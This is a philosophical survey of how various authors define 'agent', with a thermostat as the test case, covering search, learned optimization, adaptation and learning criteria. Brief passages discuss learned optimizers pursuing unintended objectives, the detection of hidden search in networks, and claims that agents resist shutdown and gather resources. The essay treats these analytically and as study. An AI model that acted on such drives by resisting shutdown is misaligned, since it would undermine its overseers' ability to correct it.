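Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as hands, motors or a gas valve. This definition covers thermostats, calculators and even clocks. Russell and Norvig describe a calculator's square-root function as a very simple agent that receives keystrokes and displays digits. They call a clock "a kind of degenerate agent" because it senses nothing and moves its hands in the same way whatever happens around it.

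Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as a computer system that can act autonomously in its environment to meet its design objectives, where "autonomously" means without the intervention of people or other systems. He holds that one can view any control system as an agent, and gives the thermostat as a simple and overused example. In his formal version, an agent is a policy, and a purely reactive agent's policy uses only the latest situation. His thermostat is purely reactive because it turns the heater off if the temperature is OK and on otherwise. A thermostat with a switching band also needs one bit of memory, which Wooldridge's agents with an internal state can have.

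He also uses the thermostat to explain the limits of perception. There are four possible situations, because the temperature is either OK or not, and John Major is either prime minister or not. The thermostat gets only two readings from the four, so it responds to a cold room in the same way whoever is in office. A system that got the same reading in every situation, like the clock, would perceive nothing, so two readings are the fewest a system can have and still perceive something.

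The "weak notion" of agency that Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995 has four conditions, which Franklin and Graesser quote in *Is It an Agent, or Just a Program?* An agent must act without direct human intervention, respond promptly to changes, take the initiative, and communicate with other agents. An ordinary thermostat meets only the first two. The one in the Indiana house received a new setpoint every hour from another controller, but Wooldridge does not count a mere exchange of data as social ability. In *Intelligent Agents*, however, he requires initiative and social ability only of "intelligent agents", so the thermostat still counts as an agent, though not an intelligent one.

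Franklin and Graesser require an autonomous agent to be part of an environment, to sense it and act on it over time, to pursue its own agenda, which a designer may have built in, and to affect what it senses later. They place the thermostat at the low end of the class, with one or two senses, a single action and "an absurdly simple control structure". The last condition excludes a payroll program, because its output normally has no effect on the data it reads next. The thermostat meets this condition because the heating it switches on warms its sensor.

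Poole and Mackworth's textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, defines an agent most broadly, as something that acts in an environment, and lists the wind and gravity as examples. They divide agents into purposive ones, which have preferences, and all others, which they call nature. They say explicitly that a thermostat is an agent and that its embedded preferences include keeping the people in the room comfortable, though the thermostat arguably does not know this. The candle example suggests that this preference belongs to the designer rather than the thermostat.

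In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl requires an agent to be a distinct entity within a larger system, and to perceive, act and be directed towards goals. He proposes mathematical definitions of entities, actions and perceptions, but not of goal-directedness. His definition therefore covers the thermostat only if the setpoint counts as a goal.

### The light switch

In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) shows how easily something can be described as an agent by treating a light switch as a very cooperative one. On this view, the switch passes current exactly when it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. The description is coherent, but Shoham concludes that it "does not buy us anything", because we understand the switch well enough to describe its mechanism more simply.

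In his view, one can describe anything in this way, so the useful question is when it is worth doing. He defines an agent as something whose state people view in terms of beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments, which puts agenthood "in the mind of the programmer". To prevent arbitrary labelling, he sets three conditions for using a mental term:

- There is a precise theory of the mental quality, and it corresponds roughly to common sense.
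- The relevant part of the machine obeys the theory.
- The theory does real work in analysing or designing the machine.

Computer networks can meet all three conditions. One processor may hold back a message because it knows that another does not yet know that the network is working again. Researchers have used a logic of knowledge to prove facts about such procedures. McCarthy's table of a thermostat's beliefs might meet the first two conditions but would probably fail the third, because an agent description of a thermostat is about as simple as a mechanical one, as Orseau and colleagues noted.

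Applied literally, the definitions give these results:

| Definition | Thermostat | Light switch | Payroll program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig | yes | yes, if a push counts as a perception | yes |
| Wooldridge | yes | no, it waits for a person | no |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | no | no | no |
| Franklin and Graesser | yes | no, the lamp does not affect what it senses | no |
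| Poole and Mackworth | yes | yes | yes |
| Biehl | if the setpoint is a goal | only if it has a goal | only if it has a goal |
| Shoham | if someone views it in mental terms | the same | the same |

Lind (2001), in *Issues in Agent-oriented Software Engineering*, would let software designers treat any component as an agent, however simple. He argues that this makes the design clearer and spares designers the arguments he had found annoying in practice over which components qualify. These are good reasons to adopt the convention within a software project, but adopting it means no longer trying to distinguish agents from other things.

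### The argument for a degenerate agent

A defender of the broad definitions can try to keep the distinction and still include the thermostat:

1. A general definition should keep its limiting cases, as definitions in mathematics do.
2. The thermostat is a limiting case of sensing and acting towards a goal.
3. There is no principled place for a clause added just to exclude it.
4. Theorems about agents should state which further features their conclusions depend on, so the definition should leave those features out.
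5. The thermostat is therefore an agent, though a degenerate one.

On the first premise, Franklin and Graesser compare their definition to that of a topological space. Mathematicians define these spaces broadly, then define special kinds and prove theorems about them. They accept that a single point qualifies as a topological space, even though it is an uninteresting one. But they do exclude some limiting cases. They don't count 1 as a prime number, because 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3 would then be different prime factorisations of 6, and factorisation into primes would no longer be unique. So mathematicians keep a limiting case only if excluding it would not improve the theory.

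The second premise depends on treating the setpoint as the thermostat's goal, which anyone who requires goals of the system's own would reject.

The third premise is convincing when the exclusion is arbitrary. If agents needed two sensors, a thermostat could qualify by also responding to humidity. If they needed more than one bit of memory, a proportional-integral controller would qualify, but a predictive controller that uses only the current reading and a forecast would not. Search and adaptation are more plausible requirements, because people have reasons for requiring them that are unrelated to thermostats.

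The fourth premise is the strongest. Richens and colleagues proved that one can extract a model of the environment from the policy of an agent that is good at many deep goals. If the definition of an agent already required a model, this result would be trivial. Under a broad definition, the result shows that the model comes from competence at varied goals, and the thermostat illustrates what happens without that variety. Virgo and colleagues likewise keep their doorstop as a trivial case instead of excluding it.

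The argument is a good reason to use a broad definition within a formal theory, but a weaker reason to change the everyday concept. Franklin and Graesser expect their definition to fail in borderline cases because they think only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries.

### Usefulness, generalisations and ordinary usage

One objection is that a class containing people, bacteria and thermostats is too broad to be useful, and the class may be even broader. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* cites Levin's argument that even a memory can be an agent, since a traumatic memory can preserve itself despite a person's attempts to suppress it.

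Franklin and Graesser agree that their class is too large to be useful and propose dividing it. They describe Brustoloni's classification into regulation agents, which react to each input without planning or learning; planning agents; and adaptive agents, which both plan and learn. The thermostat is a regulation agent. A self-tuning regulator fits none of these categories if it learns without planning. Franklin and Graesser also suggest treating learning, mobility, communication and so on as separate features and describing each agent by the ones it has, which handles the self-tuning regulator better.

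Their list of features is not quite consistent, however. They say that every agent that meets their definition is goal-oriented, meaning that it does not simply act in response to the environment. But a thermostat does little except respond to its environment, so either this explanation is too strict or the thermostat doesn't meet their definition after all.

Qualified terms also suggest that part of the dispute is about words. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* reserves "agency" for deliberation with a model but allows that other fields may need other concepts. A defender of the broad definition could agree with the paper about everything the thermostat lacks, and say "deliberating agent" where the paper says "agent".

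Another objection is that general claims about agents don't hold for thermostats. People may say, for example, that agents resist interference and gather resources because doing so makes most goals easier to achieve. But if someone turns down the dial, the thermostat simply works towards the new setpoint.

A defender can reply that such claims always needed further premises, as the thermostat shows. A system resists being switched off only if it predicts that this would harm its goal and has some action that would prevent it. The example room's predictive controller looks 24 hours ahead, but it can choose only heater settings, none of which protects its power supply, so like the thermostat it doesn't resist. It does gather a resource in a small way, by storing heat in the room before a very cold night. The on-off thermostat has the same heater but never does this, because it doesn't plan.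 The claim about resources should therefore be limited to agents that plan and have suitable options.

The word "agent" is still useful because some interesting claims hold for the whole class without extra premises. Wooldridge's point about perception applies to people as well as thermostats, since a driver cannot respond to a car in his blind spot if everything he perceives would be the same without it. The point also applies to a payroll program, which Franklin and Graesser's narrower definition excludes, so it does not depend on that definition. Their condition that an agent's actions affect what it senses later supports the more specific claim that a system that senses the results of its actions can correct for disturbances it cannot identify, as the cruise control does on hills.

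Ordinary usage also counts against the broad definitions. Wooldridge admits that we are not used to thinking of thermostats as agents. Terry Payne, in his lecture slides for *Multi-Agent Systems*, lists the thermostat among "simple (uninteresting) agents", but observes that most adults would find Shoham's description of the light switch absurd. Usage is a guide because a definition of "agent" that excluded people would be defining something else. But it need not settle the borderline cases, just as botanists count tomatoes as berries although few shoppers would.

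Biehl suggests a more demanding test. A formal definition would be accepted if researchers could use it to predict when something widely recognised as an agent will appear, such as a bacterium in a beaker of suitable chemicals. He says his own definition has not passed this test and is unlikely to soon.

Russell and Norvig avoid the conflict with ordinary usage by treating the concept of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and non-agents. In a later edition, they add that viewing a calculator as an agent would hardly help anyone understand it. On this view, calling the thermostat an agent means only that it can be analysed as one, whether or not the analysis is worth doing.

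### A thermostat that controls no heater

A website could do a thermostat's calculation. A visitor would type in the setpoint, the room temperature and whether the heater is running, and the page would display "on" or "off". The site would follow the same rule as the thermostat, but it seems no more like an agent than a calculator does. The calculation alone therefore can't explain why the thermostat seems like one.

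The broad definitions differ on whether the website is an agent. Russell and Norvig count it as one because they accept keyboard input and characters on a screen as an environment. Franklin and Graesser do not, because what the site displays does not affect what it reads next. They hold that a system is an agent only relative to an environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark. The website resembles MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on blood infections. Wooldridge calls such programs disembodied because they get their information from a user and give advice to a person instead of acting on the world.

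Now suppose a householder consults the site every few minutes, types in the thermometer reading and sets the heater as instructed. The room stays close to the band between 19°C and 21°C, and each reading depends partly on the site's earlier answers. The feedback loop is complete again, with a person in place of the wires. She is an agent in her own right and could ignore the advice, but if a sensor and a relay replaced her, the result would be an ordinary thermostat. Under the broad definitions, agency therefore belongs to a controller together with its connections, not to the rule it follows.

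McCarthy's thermostat with cut wires is an intermediate case. It still senses the room, and he still ascribed beliefs to it, but it can no longer change anything, so it no longer appears to be an agent. Having a belief and being an agent are therefore separate matters, even for a thermostat.

A person whose switch stops working can still act in other ways, but the thermostat has only one action, and it depends on the wire to the furnace. Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, the thermostat's agency also depends on where the sensor is. If someone moved the sensor to the garden, every part would still work, but the heat would no longer affect the readings, so there would be no agent. On their account, the agent is the wall unit together with its heater, and only while the air it heats reaches the sensor. *Discovering Agents* draws the boundary wider, since it finds an agent only when it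 includes the process that created the thermostat. Anyone who thinks agency lies in the controller itself has to name something the controller does that would still count as agency with the wires cut.

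## Search as the dividing line

If someone cuts the wires between the example room's predictive controller and its heater, the controller still calculates what would happen at different heater settings and selects the best one. An on-off thermostat with cut wires only registers that the room is cold. On one view, this is the important difference because an agent must search, which means generating possible actions or plans, scoring them against a criterion, and choosing one that scores well.

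### Optimisers and the things they optimise

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an "optimizer" as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function it explicitly represents. The term covers more than agents, since it includes any algorithm that trains a neural network by searching for better weights.

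Hubinger and colleagues contrast optimisers with a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but runs no search. The optimiser was the person who looked through possible tools for one that would hold water. They use "purpose" for the job someone optimised a system to do, and "goal" for what the system itself optimises for. By this definition, a thermostat has a purpose but no goal, because it never compares ways of reaching its target temperature. It still comes closer to having a goal than a bottle cap does, because its dial explicitly represents that target.

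On the AXRP podcast (2021), Hubinger called this definition "very mechanistic" and mentioned Dennett's intentional stance and Flint's essay as alternatives. Because the definition depends on a system's internal algorithm rather than its behaviour, it avoids the problem of invented goals that McGregor and colleagues raised for behavioural tests. Even a brick maximises a score that is 1 for doing whatever it does and 0 for anything else, but it doesn't use the score to choose anything, so the search criterion excludes it.

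*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* sets a stricter condition by requiring agents to search with a model of the world. In the paper's example, a person deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus copies her model of the world once for each option and imagines taking that option in the copy. If the chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and exercise is worth +5, walking has an expected value of 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5, or −3. She takes the bus if its value is higher. The paper classes a thermostat with simple reflex agents, which follow fixed rules, and sets it aside.

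The paper supports this choice partly with psychology. It cites an experiment in which people felt most in control when they had alternative actions with different outcomes. That is evidence about when people feel like agents, which may differ from when they are agents.

### New means to an end

People expect an agent to find another way when the usual one is blocked. Search explains how a system can do this, whereas a fixed rule seems able to produce only the responses its maker built in. The predictive controller preheats the room before a very cold night, although nobody programmed that specific response. If an engineer fitted motorised shutters, added their effect to the model and included their positions among the available settings, the same controller could start closing them on cold nights. The thermostat would need a new rule to use the shutters.

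Hubinger and colleagues sketch a model of when search is worth having. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still under consideration. A designer has P bits to spend and must prepare a system for N kinds of situation, each of which needs a different policy. Building a search procedure that contributes x bits in every situation costs f(x), and the designer spreads the rest over the N situations. Each situation then gets:

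(P − f(x))/N + x

Suppose the designer has 1,000 bits to divide equally among the kinds of situation, and a search procedure uses 200 of them but adds 10 bits to each kind. With five kinds of situation, each gets 200 bits without search and 170 with it. With a hundred kinds, each gets 10 bits without search and 18 with it. Search gives each kind more bits when there are more than twenty kinds.

Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, but it fits some familiar cases. Simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, while the best chess and go programs in 2019 searched through possible moves. Heating one room with one heater is more like tic-tac-toe. In the model, search is an efficient way to deal with variety, but not a required one. Hubinger and colleagues write in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

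### Selection and control

Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to Hubinger and colleagues, argues that the word "optimisation" covers two different things. A selection process tries out many options, gets feedback on each, and outputs one. Only the output matters, so trying a bad option only wastes time. A control process follows a single path, and every action along it has consequences. A heat-seeking missile, for example, can't test one flight path and then go back and choose another. By this distinction, the thermostat is a controller, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection.

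Demski describes a series of systems to show what the definition leaves out:

- A bottle cap has no meaningful sensors or actuators.
- A thermostat has both, and corrects what it senses.
- A plant is like a very complex thermostat, and achieves complicated things without any obvious stored target.
- A guided missile may use a simple model to track its target, but it probably steers by formulas instead of comparing plans.
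- A chess program has to play each game well, and does so by searching through moves.

The chess program is the first in the series that clearly meets the search definition, but Demski thinks things become "agent-like" earlier in the series. Hubinger and colleagues hold that plants merely carry out heuristics that evolution selected and are not trying to achieve anything. Requiring search for agency therefore excludes plants, and presumably bacteria.

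Selection and control often occur together. A predictive controller contains a selection process, and engineers often use a selection process to design controllers. Demski notes that a search inside a controller is limited by the controller's model, so a system may find the best plan in its model and still do badly in the world.

### A search stored as three lines

Control engineers can do the search before the device runs. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad et al., 2002) presents an algorithm that solves a predictive controller's problem in advance. For linear plants with limits on their inputs and states, and a quadratic cost, the solution is a set of linear rules that join without jumps. The device then only has to find and apply the rule for the present state. Engineers call this explicit model predictive control.

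The method is easy to follow for the example room with a horizon of one hour. Suppose it is always 0°C outside, and the controller chooses the heater setting u, between 0 and 1, to minimise:

J = (T_next − 20)² + 5(u − 0.80)², where T_next = 0.905T + 2.375u

A device that searches could do this by trial. At 19.5°C, it might compare three settings:

| Heater setting | Predicted temperature after an hour | Cost J |
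|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19.55°C | 0.205 |
| 0.9 | 19.79°C | 0.096 |
| 1.0 | 20.02°C | 0.201 |

It would choose 0.9. But an engineer can find the minimum for every temperature at once by setting the derivative of J to zero, which gives u = 0.80 + 0.20(20 − T). Where this formula asks for more than full power or less than none, the best setting is the nearest limit. The complete solution is:

- below about 19.0°C, u = 1
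- from 19.0°C to 24.0°C, u = 0.80 + 0.20(20 − T)
- above about 24.0°C, u = 0

This is a proportional controller with a reset value. With a two-hour horizon, the full plan has five cases, because the second hour's setting can also reach a limit. The first hour's setting still follows three lines, with a slope of 0.23 and limits at 19.1°C and 23.4°C. A device programmed with these lines heats the room exactly as the searching device does, but without searching through alternatives.

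The table also weakens the claim that a fixed rule cannot produce new means to an end. An explicit controller that took the weather forecast as an input would preheat the room before a very cold night, even if no engineer had thought of preheating. The search during design would have found that strategy, and the device would only carry it out.

### Kalman's inverse problem

In 1964, Rudolf Kalman, after whom the Kalman filter is named, asked the opposite question. Given a feedback rule, is there a cost function for which it is the best possible rule? For the example room, the answer takes a few lines. Let x be the room's temperature minus 20°C, and v the heater setting minus 0.80. The equation for the room becomes:

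dx/dt = 2.5v − 0.1x

Take any proportional rule v = −Kx with K greater than zero, and give it the cost ∫(qx² + v²) dt with q = K² + 0.08K. For every way of running the heater that keeps this cost finite, some algebra turns it into:

total cost = ∫(v + Kx)² dt + 0.4K x(0)²

The last term depends only on the starting temperature, so the controller cannot change it. The integral is never negative, and it is zero only if v = −Kx throughout. The rule is therefore optimal, as long as the heater stays within its limits. A gain of 0.2 is optimal when q is 0.056, a gain of 1 when q is 1.08, and a gain of 10 when q is 100.8. Even a positive gain picked at random would be optimal for some value of q.

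The result excludes some rules. If the controller is wired backwards with a large gain, the room's temperature moves further and further from 20°C and the cost grows without limit. If it is wired backwards with a small enough gain, q would be negative, so the cost function would have to reward being at the wrong temperature. For plants with several states and one input, Kalman found that, under certain technical conditions, a stabilising linear rule is optimal for some quadratic cost when the feedback does not amplify disturbances at any frequency. Many ordinary controllers meet this condition, though they perform no optimisation.

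The on-off thermostat's rule isn't linear, but one can find a cost for it too. With a band of d degrees on either side of 20°C, the average squared error is about d²/3, and a heating cycle takes about 5d hours. If each cycle causes wear worth c, the average cost per hour is:

d²/3 + c/(5d)

This is lowest when d³ = 0.3c, so the best symmetrical band is one degree if one cycle is as bad as spending 3.3 hours one degree from the setpoint.

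These results support Hubinger and colleagues' decision to look inside the system, because if almost any sensible feedback rule is optimal for some objective, then optimal behaviour is not evidence of search.

### Behavioural twins

The searching controller and the three-line table give the same output for every reading, which creates a dilemma for the search criterion. If only search in the running device counts, the controller is an agent and the table is not, although an observer could not tell them apart by their behaviour. If search during design also counts, the table qualifies, but so do the bottle cap and a thermostat whose maker calculated the best band.

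Hubinger and colleagues choose the first option. They say that a model that stores the correct output for every input separately can never be an optimiser. This position is consistent. If one pupil memorises the answers to a test and another works them out, both may write the same thing, but we would say that only the second did the calculation. The comparison shows only that the twins differ in what they do internally, and it takes a further argument to show that agency depends on that difference.

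It is also unclear how much a device has to do to count as searching. A controller for the one-hour problem could try a hundred settings, move step by step down the slope of the cost function, or calculate the minimum with one line of algebra. The last method uses the same formula as the table and resembles Demski's missile. An explicit controller with many rules has to look for the one that applies, and engineers have designed search trees to speed this up. This lookup doesn't meet the definition, because the controller doesn't compare the rules by how well they would heat the room.

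### The size of the table

Defenders of the criterion can point out that twins are possible only in simple cases. To preheat the example room, a table would need 25 inputs (the present temperature and 24 hourly forecasts). Each of the 24 planned settings can be at its upper limit, at its lower limit or in between, which gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, combinations. Most of these are never the best plan, so the real table would be much smaller, but its size is hard to predict. Jones and Zeilinger's lecture *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control* describes a problem with only two states and one input, where changing a single weight in the cost function produced tables of 11, 39 or 315 regions. The number of regions tends to grow exponentially with the number of constraints, so engineers use explicit control mostly for small problems.

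*Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* makes a similar reply. A lookup table for getting to campus would need an entry for every combination of weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. The paper concludes that a system that chooses well across many such situations must in effect contain a model and use it while deciding. But it grants that ordinary systems differ in this respect only by degree.

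The conclusion leaves out policies that are neither tables nor searches. AlphaGo's policy network, Orseau and colleagues' example of a system that plays well without searching, has far too few weights to list an answer for every position, so it must have compressed what it learned from training. The reply therefore makes search a good sign of competence in complicated surroundings, where tables soon become impossible, but it doesn't distinguish the twins in the example room, where the table has only three lines.

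### Changing the goal or the model

The twins also differ in how they can be corrected. Suppose the builder's work again raises the heat loss to 0.24 kW per degree. At first both devices let the room settle at about 19.4°C, because the table was calculated from the old model and the search still uses it. A proportional-integral controller, which doesn't search, would bring the room back to 20°C. If an engineer corrects the heat loss in the searching device's model and the steady heater setting in its cost function, its next search will use the new values and it too will hold 20°C. The other device's table contains no number for the heat loss, so someone has to calculate a new table.

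The searching device also adjusts immediately when its goal changes, such as when the owner raises the penalty on heating to save energy. An engineer can prepare a table for some changes by making them inputs. The setpoint can be an input, which is why a thermostat's dial works, but the standard method for building these tables cannot treat the model or the cost function's weights as inputs.

This is a stronger reply than the one about size, because it applies even to a table of three lines. It means that the twins match only over the inputs for which someone prepared the table. One could answer that the engineer, not the searching device, corrected the device's model, and that she could equally well have installed a new table. The searching device makes her work easier, since she has to change only a couple of numbers, but she made the adaptation in both cases.

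### Predicting untested behaviour

Inner structure also matters for predicting what a system will do in untested conditions. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a system trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door happens to be red. Searching for doors and searching for red things would lead to the same behaviour in training. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, a system searching for doors would go to a door, while one searching for red things would go to a red object. A system following a table of memorised turns might do neither. The record of past behaviour would fit all three systems, but an observer who knew which objective the search used could predict the new behaviour.

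Search is a useful dividing line only if people can find out whether a system searches. An engineer can check a heating controller by reading its program, but trained networks are harder to check. TreeQN plans by tree search because its designers built that in, but other networks might learn to search without anyone intending it. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought this would be hard to detect, because researchers understood little of what happened inside networks and had no precise definition of an optimiser. In principle, researchers could look for activity in a chess network that represents a move several turns ahead, alter it, and see whether the network's next move changes as expected. Such a change would suggest the network looks ahead, but not that it compares several lines of play.

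Such predictions are useful, which is a good reason to classify systems by whether they search. It is a weaker reason to call only those that search "agents", because a researcher could make the same predictions by calling them "searchers".

A controller can also both search and look up stored answers. Suppose the predictive controller saves each answer it works out. It would search on the first very cold night, and if the same forecast and temperatures recurred a week later, it would look up the stored plan. It would be odd to say that it was an agent only on the first night. Similarly, someone who walks to campus every day out of habit, without thinking about the bus, is still an agent. The criterion is therefore more plausible if it requires the ability to search when no stored answer fits, rather than a search behind every action. The controller with saved answers and the habitual walker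 then qualify, while the thermostat and the three-line table do not. But as long as it stays 0°C outside and nobody alters the room or the goal, the table always has an answer. The controller that matches the table's behavior by searching would then count as an agent because of an ability that makes no difference to how it heats the room.

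## Learning and policy adaptation as the dividing line

The searching controller and the three-line table work differently inside, but they would make the same mistake if an electrician replaced the example room's heater with a cooler. Both would run the cooler at full power as the room got colder, while a person with a thermometer and a switch would soon turn it off. On another view of agency, this difference between the person and the controllers is the important one, because an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions came to have different effects.

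In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton and colleagues adopt this as their definition and turn it into a test. They start from Dennett's idea that an agent acts for reasons, meaning that it does something because it expects a result it wants. A firm sets its price to make a profit, so it would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it would not change size if the pipe were wider.

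### The mouse on the ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chance of getting the cheese is:

- if it goes right, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
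- if it goes left, 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30

A mouse that wants cheese therefore goes right. If experimenters lower q to 0.1, the two figures swap, and a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. The figures also swap if q stays at 0.9 but the ice becomes so slippery that p falls to 0.25, in which case the mouse should go left in order to slide right.

The mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese are object-level variables, which describe what happens in one trial. Each of them has a mechanism variable, which fixes how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism behind the choice is the mouse's policy, the one behind its position is p, and the one behind the cheese is q. An experimenter can therefore intervene in two ways:

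- **An object-level intervention** changes what happens in one trial after the policy is already in place. For example, the experimenter might lift the mouse into the left-hand square. The policy stays the same.
- **A mechanism intervention** changes how things work in every trial, for example by putting salt on the ice, and gives the mouse a chance to adapt to the change.

To find agents, the experimenter mainly needs mechanism interventions. The procedure is roughly this:

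1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see which mechanisms respond. The mouse's policy responds to changes in both the ice and the cheese.
2. Find out which variables matter to the mouse for their own sake. If the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so it values its position only as a means. Nothing comes after the cheese in this model, so the response to the cheese survives this check.
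3. Check that the policy responds because of what the choice brings about. If the mouse's position no longer depends on its choice, the mouse has no reason to adjust to where the cheese is, and the response should disappear.
4. If a response passes both checks, label the choice a decision and the variable that matters for its own sake a utility, or goal. Decisions and utilities linked in this way belong to the same agent.

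Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure finds the right decisions and goals, assuming that agents always choose the best policy for their goals, don't switch between equally good policies without a reason, and have separate goals. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, the procedure reports them as one agent.

### A thermostat whose heater cools

To apply the procedure to a thermostat, let the decision be its signal to the heater and the goal be a room close to 20°C. The mechanism behind the signal is the thermostat's rule. The mechanism behind the room's temperature includes the heater's effect, which the intervention in *Discovering Agents* reverses. If the example room's device now cools as strongly as it used to heat, the room obeys:

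2 dT/dt = −5u − 0.2(T − T_out)

Suppose it is 0°C outside and the room has just cooled to 19°C. The old rule switches the device on. At full power the room would level off at −25°C, and t hours later its temperature is:

T = −25 + 44e^(−t/10)

The room reaches 0°C after about 5 hours and 40 minutes, and −21°C after a day. Because the reading never rises to 21°C, the thermostat never switches the device off.

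If the heater cooled the room instead of warming it, the thermostat would still follow the same rule. The first step of the procedure therefore shows no response, so the thermostat alone is not an agent.

The other controllers with fixed rules fail in the same way. The proportional-integral controller's running total grows as long as the room is too cold, which strengthens the call for heat. The predictive controller's model still assumes that the device warms the room, so every new plan calls for full power. A self-tuning regulator that also estimated the heater's power would arrive at about −5 kW and could leave the device off, even if it never compared alternative plans. The boundary of agency therefore falls in a different place depending on whether the criterion is search or adaptation.

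The thermostat passes if one includes its creation process. In the procedure, the mechanism behind the signal is then the process that produced the rule, and that process responds to what the heater does.

The paper treats reinforcement learning in the same way. Engineers often freeze a policy after training. If they trained one to run a heater and then replaced the heater with a cooler, the frozen policy would generally keep the cooler on in a cold room. Retraining it with the cooler would produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent but the frozen policy generally does not. There can be exceptions, because a network with fixed weights may still store information about the effects of its recent actions and use it to change its behavior.

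A system that keeps learning can pass the test for agency without counting the process that created it. The paper's example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts, like a gambler at a row of slot machines. Each result changes the rule it uses for the next choice, so its policy responds to the payouts.

Including the creation process also distinguishes the thermostat from the table that was filled in by coin tosses and happens to match its behaviour. If the heater had been reversed, the thermostat's designers would have taken that into account, but the coins would have landed the same way.

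### Dretske on learning and design

Dretske arrived at a similar condition by asking what explains a piece of behaviour. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, uses a household thermostat to illustrate Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When the furnace comes on at three in the morning, the triggering cause is the fall in temperature, which explains why it comes on then. The structuring cause is the way somebody built and wired the system, which explains why a fall in temperature turns on the furnace rather than the garage light.

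In "Machines, Plants and Animals" (1999), Dretske held that agency requires an inner state that has its job because of what it indicates to the system itself. Learners meet this requirement, but in an ordinary thermostat, a metal strip has its job because its bend indicated the temperature to the designer, who therefore connected it to the furnace switch.

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sets out the theory as three conditions:

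- An internal state of the system correlates with some feature of its surroundings.
- The system learns to produce a certain output when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because of the correlation.

Butlin's example is a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. If the pellets taste good, the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. A thermostat also enters a certain state when the room is cold, but it never learned to respond by calling for heat.

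Learning could also determine what a thermostat's belief is about. In the candle example, it was unclear whether "too hot" described the room or the sensor. Suppose a thermostat starts with no rule and has a button that people press when they feel cold. It learns to turn on the heat at low readings because those readings have coincided with presses. People press the button because the air is cold, so low readings came to trigger heating because they indicated cold air. If a candle then warms the sensor in a cold room, the thermostat is wrong about the room by a standard that comes from its own history, although a designer still decided that button presses should train the thermostat.

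According to Butlin, Dennett asked why the connection must come from learning when evolution or design could produce the same one. One answer is that thermostats would otherwise count as agents, as would plants such as the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this answer unsatisfying, and it assumes that such things are not agents. He suggests that the learning requirement might be better supported by Russell and Norvig's idea of autonomy, which requires an agent to rely to some extent on more than its designers' knowledge.

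Butlin accepts the learning requirement for the sake of argument but thinks the theory counts too many systems as agents. AlexNet, a neural network trained to sort images into 1,000 categories, meets all three conditions. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connects them to the label "panda" because of that correlation. But AlexNet pursues no goal, and the label it gives one image has no effect on which image comes next. Butlin therefore adds that an agent must be able to act for the sake of later results. A system trained by reinforcement learning can do this, for example by giving up an immediate reward to reach a position that offers larger ones.

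AlexNet has learned a great deal and the thermostat has learned nothing, but only the thermostat affects its own later inputs.

Dretske's condition concerns a system's past, whereas the definition in *Discovering Agents* concerns what the system would do if things were different. The difference matters when a policy is frozen. Butlin counts systems trained by reinforcement learning as agents because of how they acquired their behaviour, which freezing the policy does not change.

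| System | Would change its own rule if its effects changed | Its creation process would have produced a different rule | Learned its response |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-off thermostat | no | yes | no |
| Table filled in by coin tosses | no | no | no |
| Predictive controller with a fixed model | no | yes | no |
| Frozen reinforcement-learning policy | generally no | yes | yes |
| Bandit algorithm that keeps learning | yes | not needed | yes |

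### Very simple machines that adapt

Ashby's homeostat, built in the 1940s, adapted by trial and error. It had four connected units, each with a pivoting magnet that moved in response to currents from all four. If a magnet moved too far from the centre, a stepping switch changed that unit's connections to the next setting in a random list, and kept doing so until the machine became stable. Each unit had 25 settings, which gave 390,625 combinations. If an experimenter reversed one of the connections, the machine could become unstable, switch to new settings and stabilise again.

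A thermostat could do something similar by tossing a coin if the example room's heater were replaced with a heat pump that can heat or cool at up to 5 kW. When the room's temperature is more than three degrees from the setpoint and still moving away, the thermostat tosses the coin to choose between its usual rule and the opposite one. If it chooses the wrong rule, the temperature keeps moving away and the thermostat tosses again. It needs two tosses on average to find the right rule.

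In 1983 the mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed that a controller can also manage this without chance. It need not know in advance whether its output pushes the plant up or down. A common version of the idea, with e for the error and k for a stored number, needs only two equations:

- u = k² cos(k) e
- dk/dt = 4e²

Here u ranges from −1 to 1, and the number 4 sets how fast k grows. As k increases, the factor k² cos(k) alternates between positive and negative values in increasingly large swings. The controller therefore pushes one way and then the other, and k stops changing when the error disappears.

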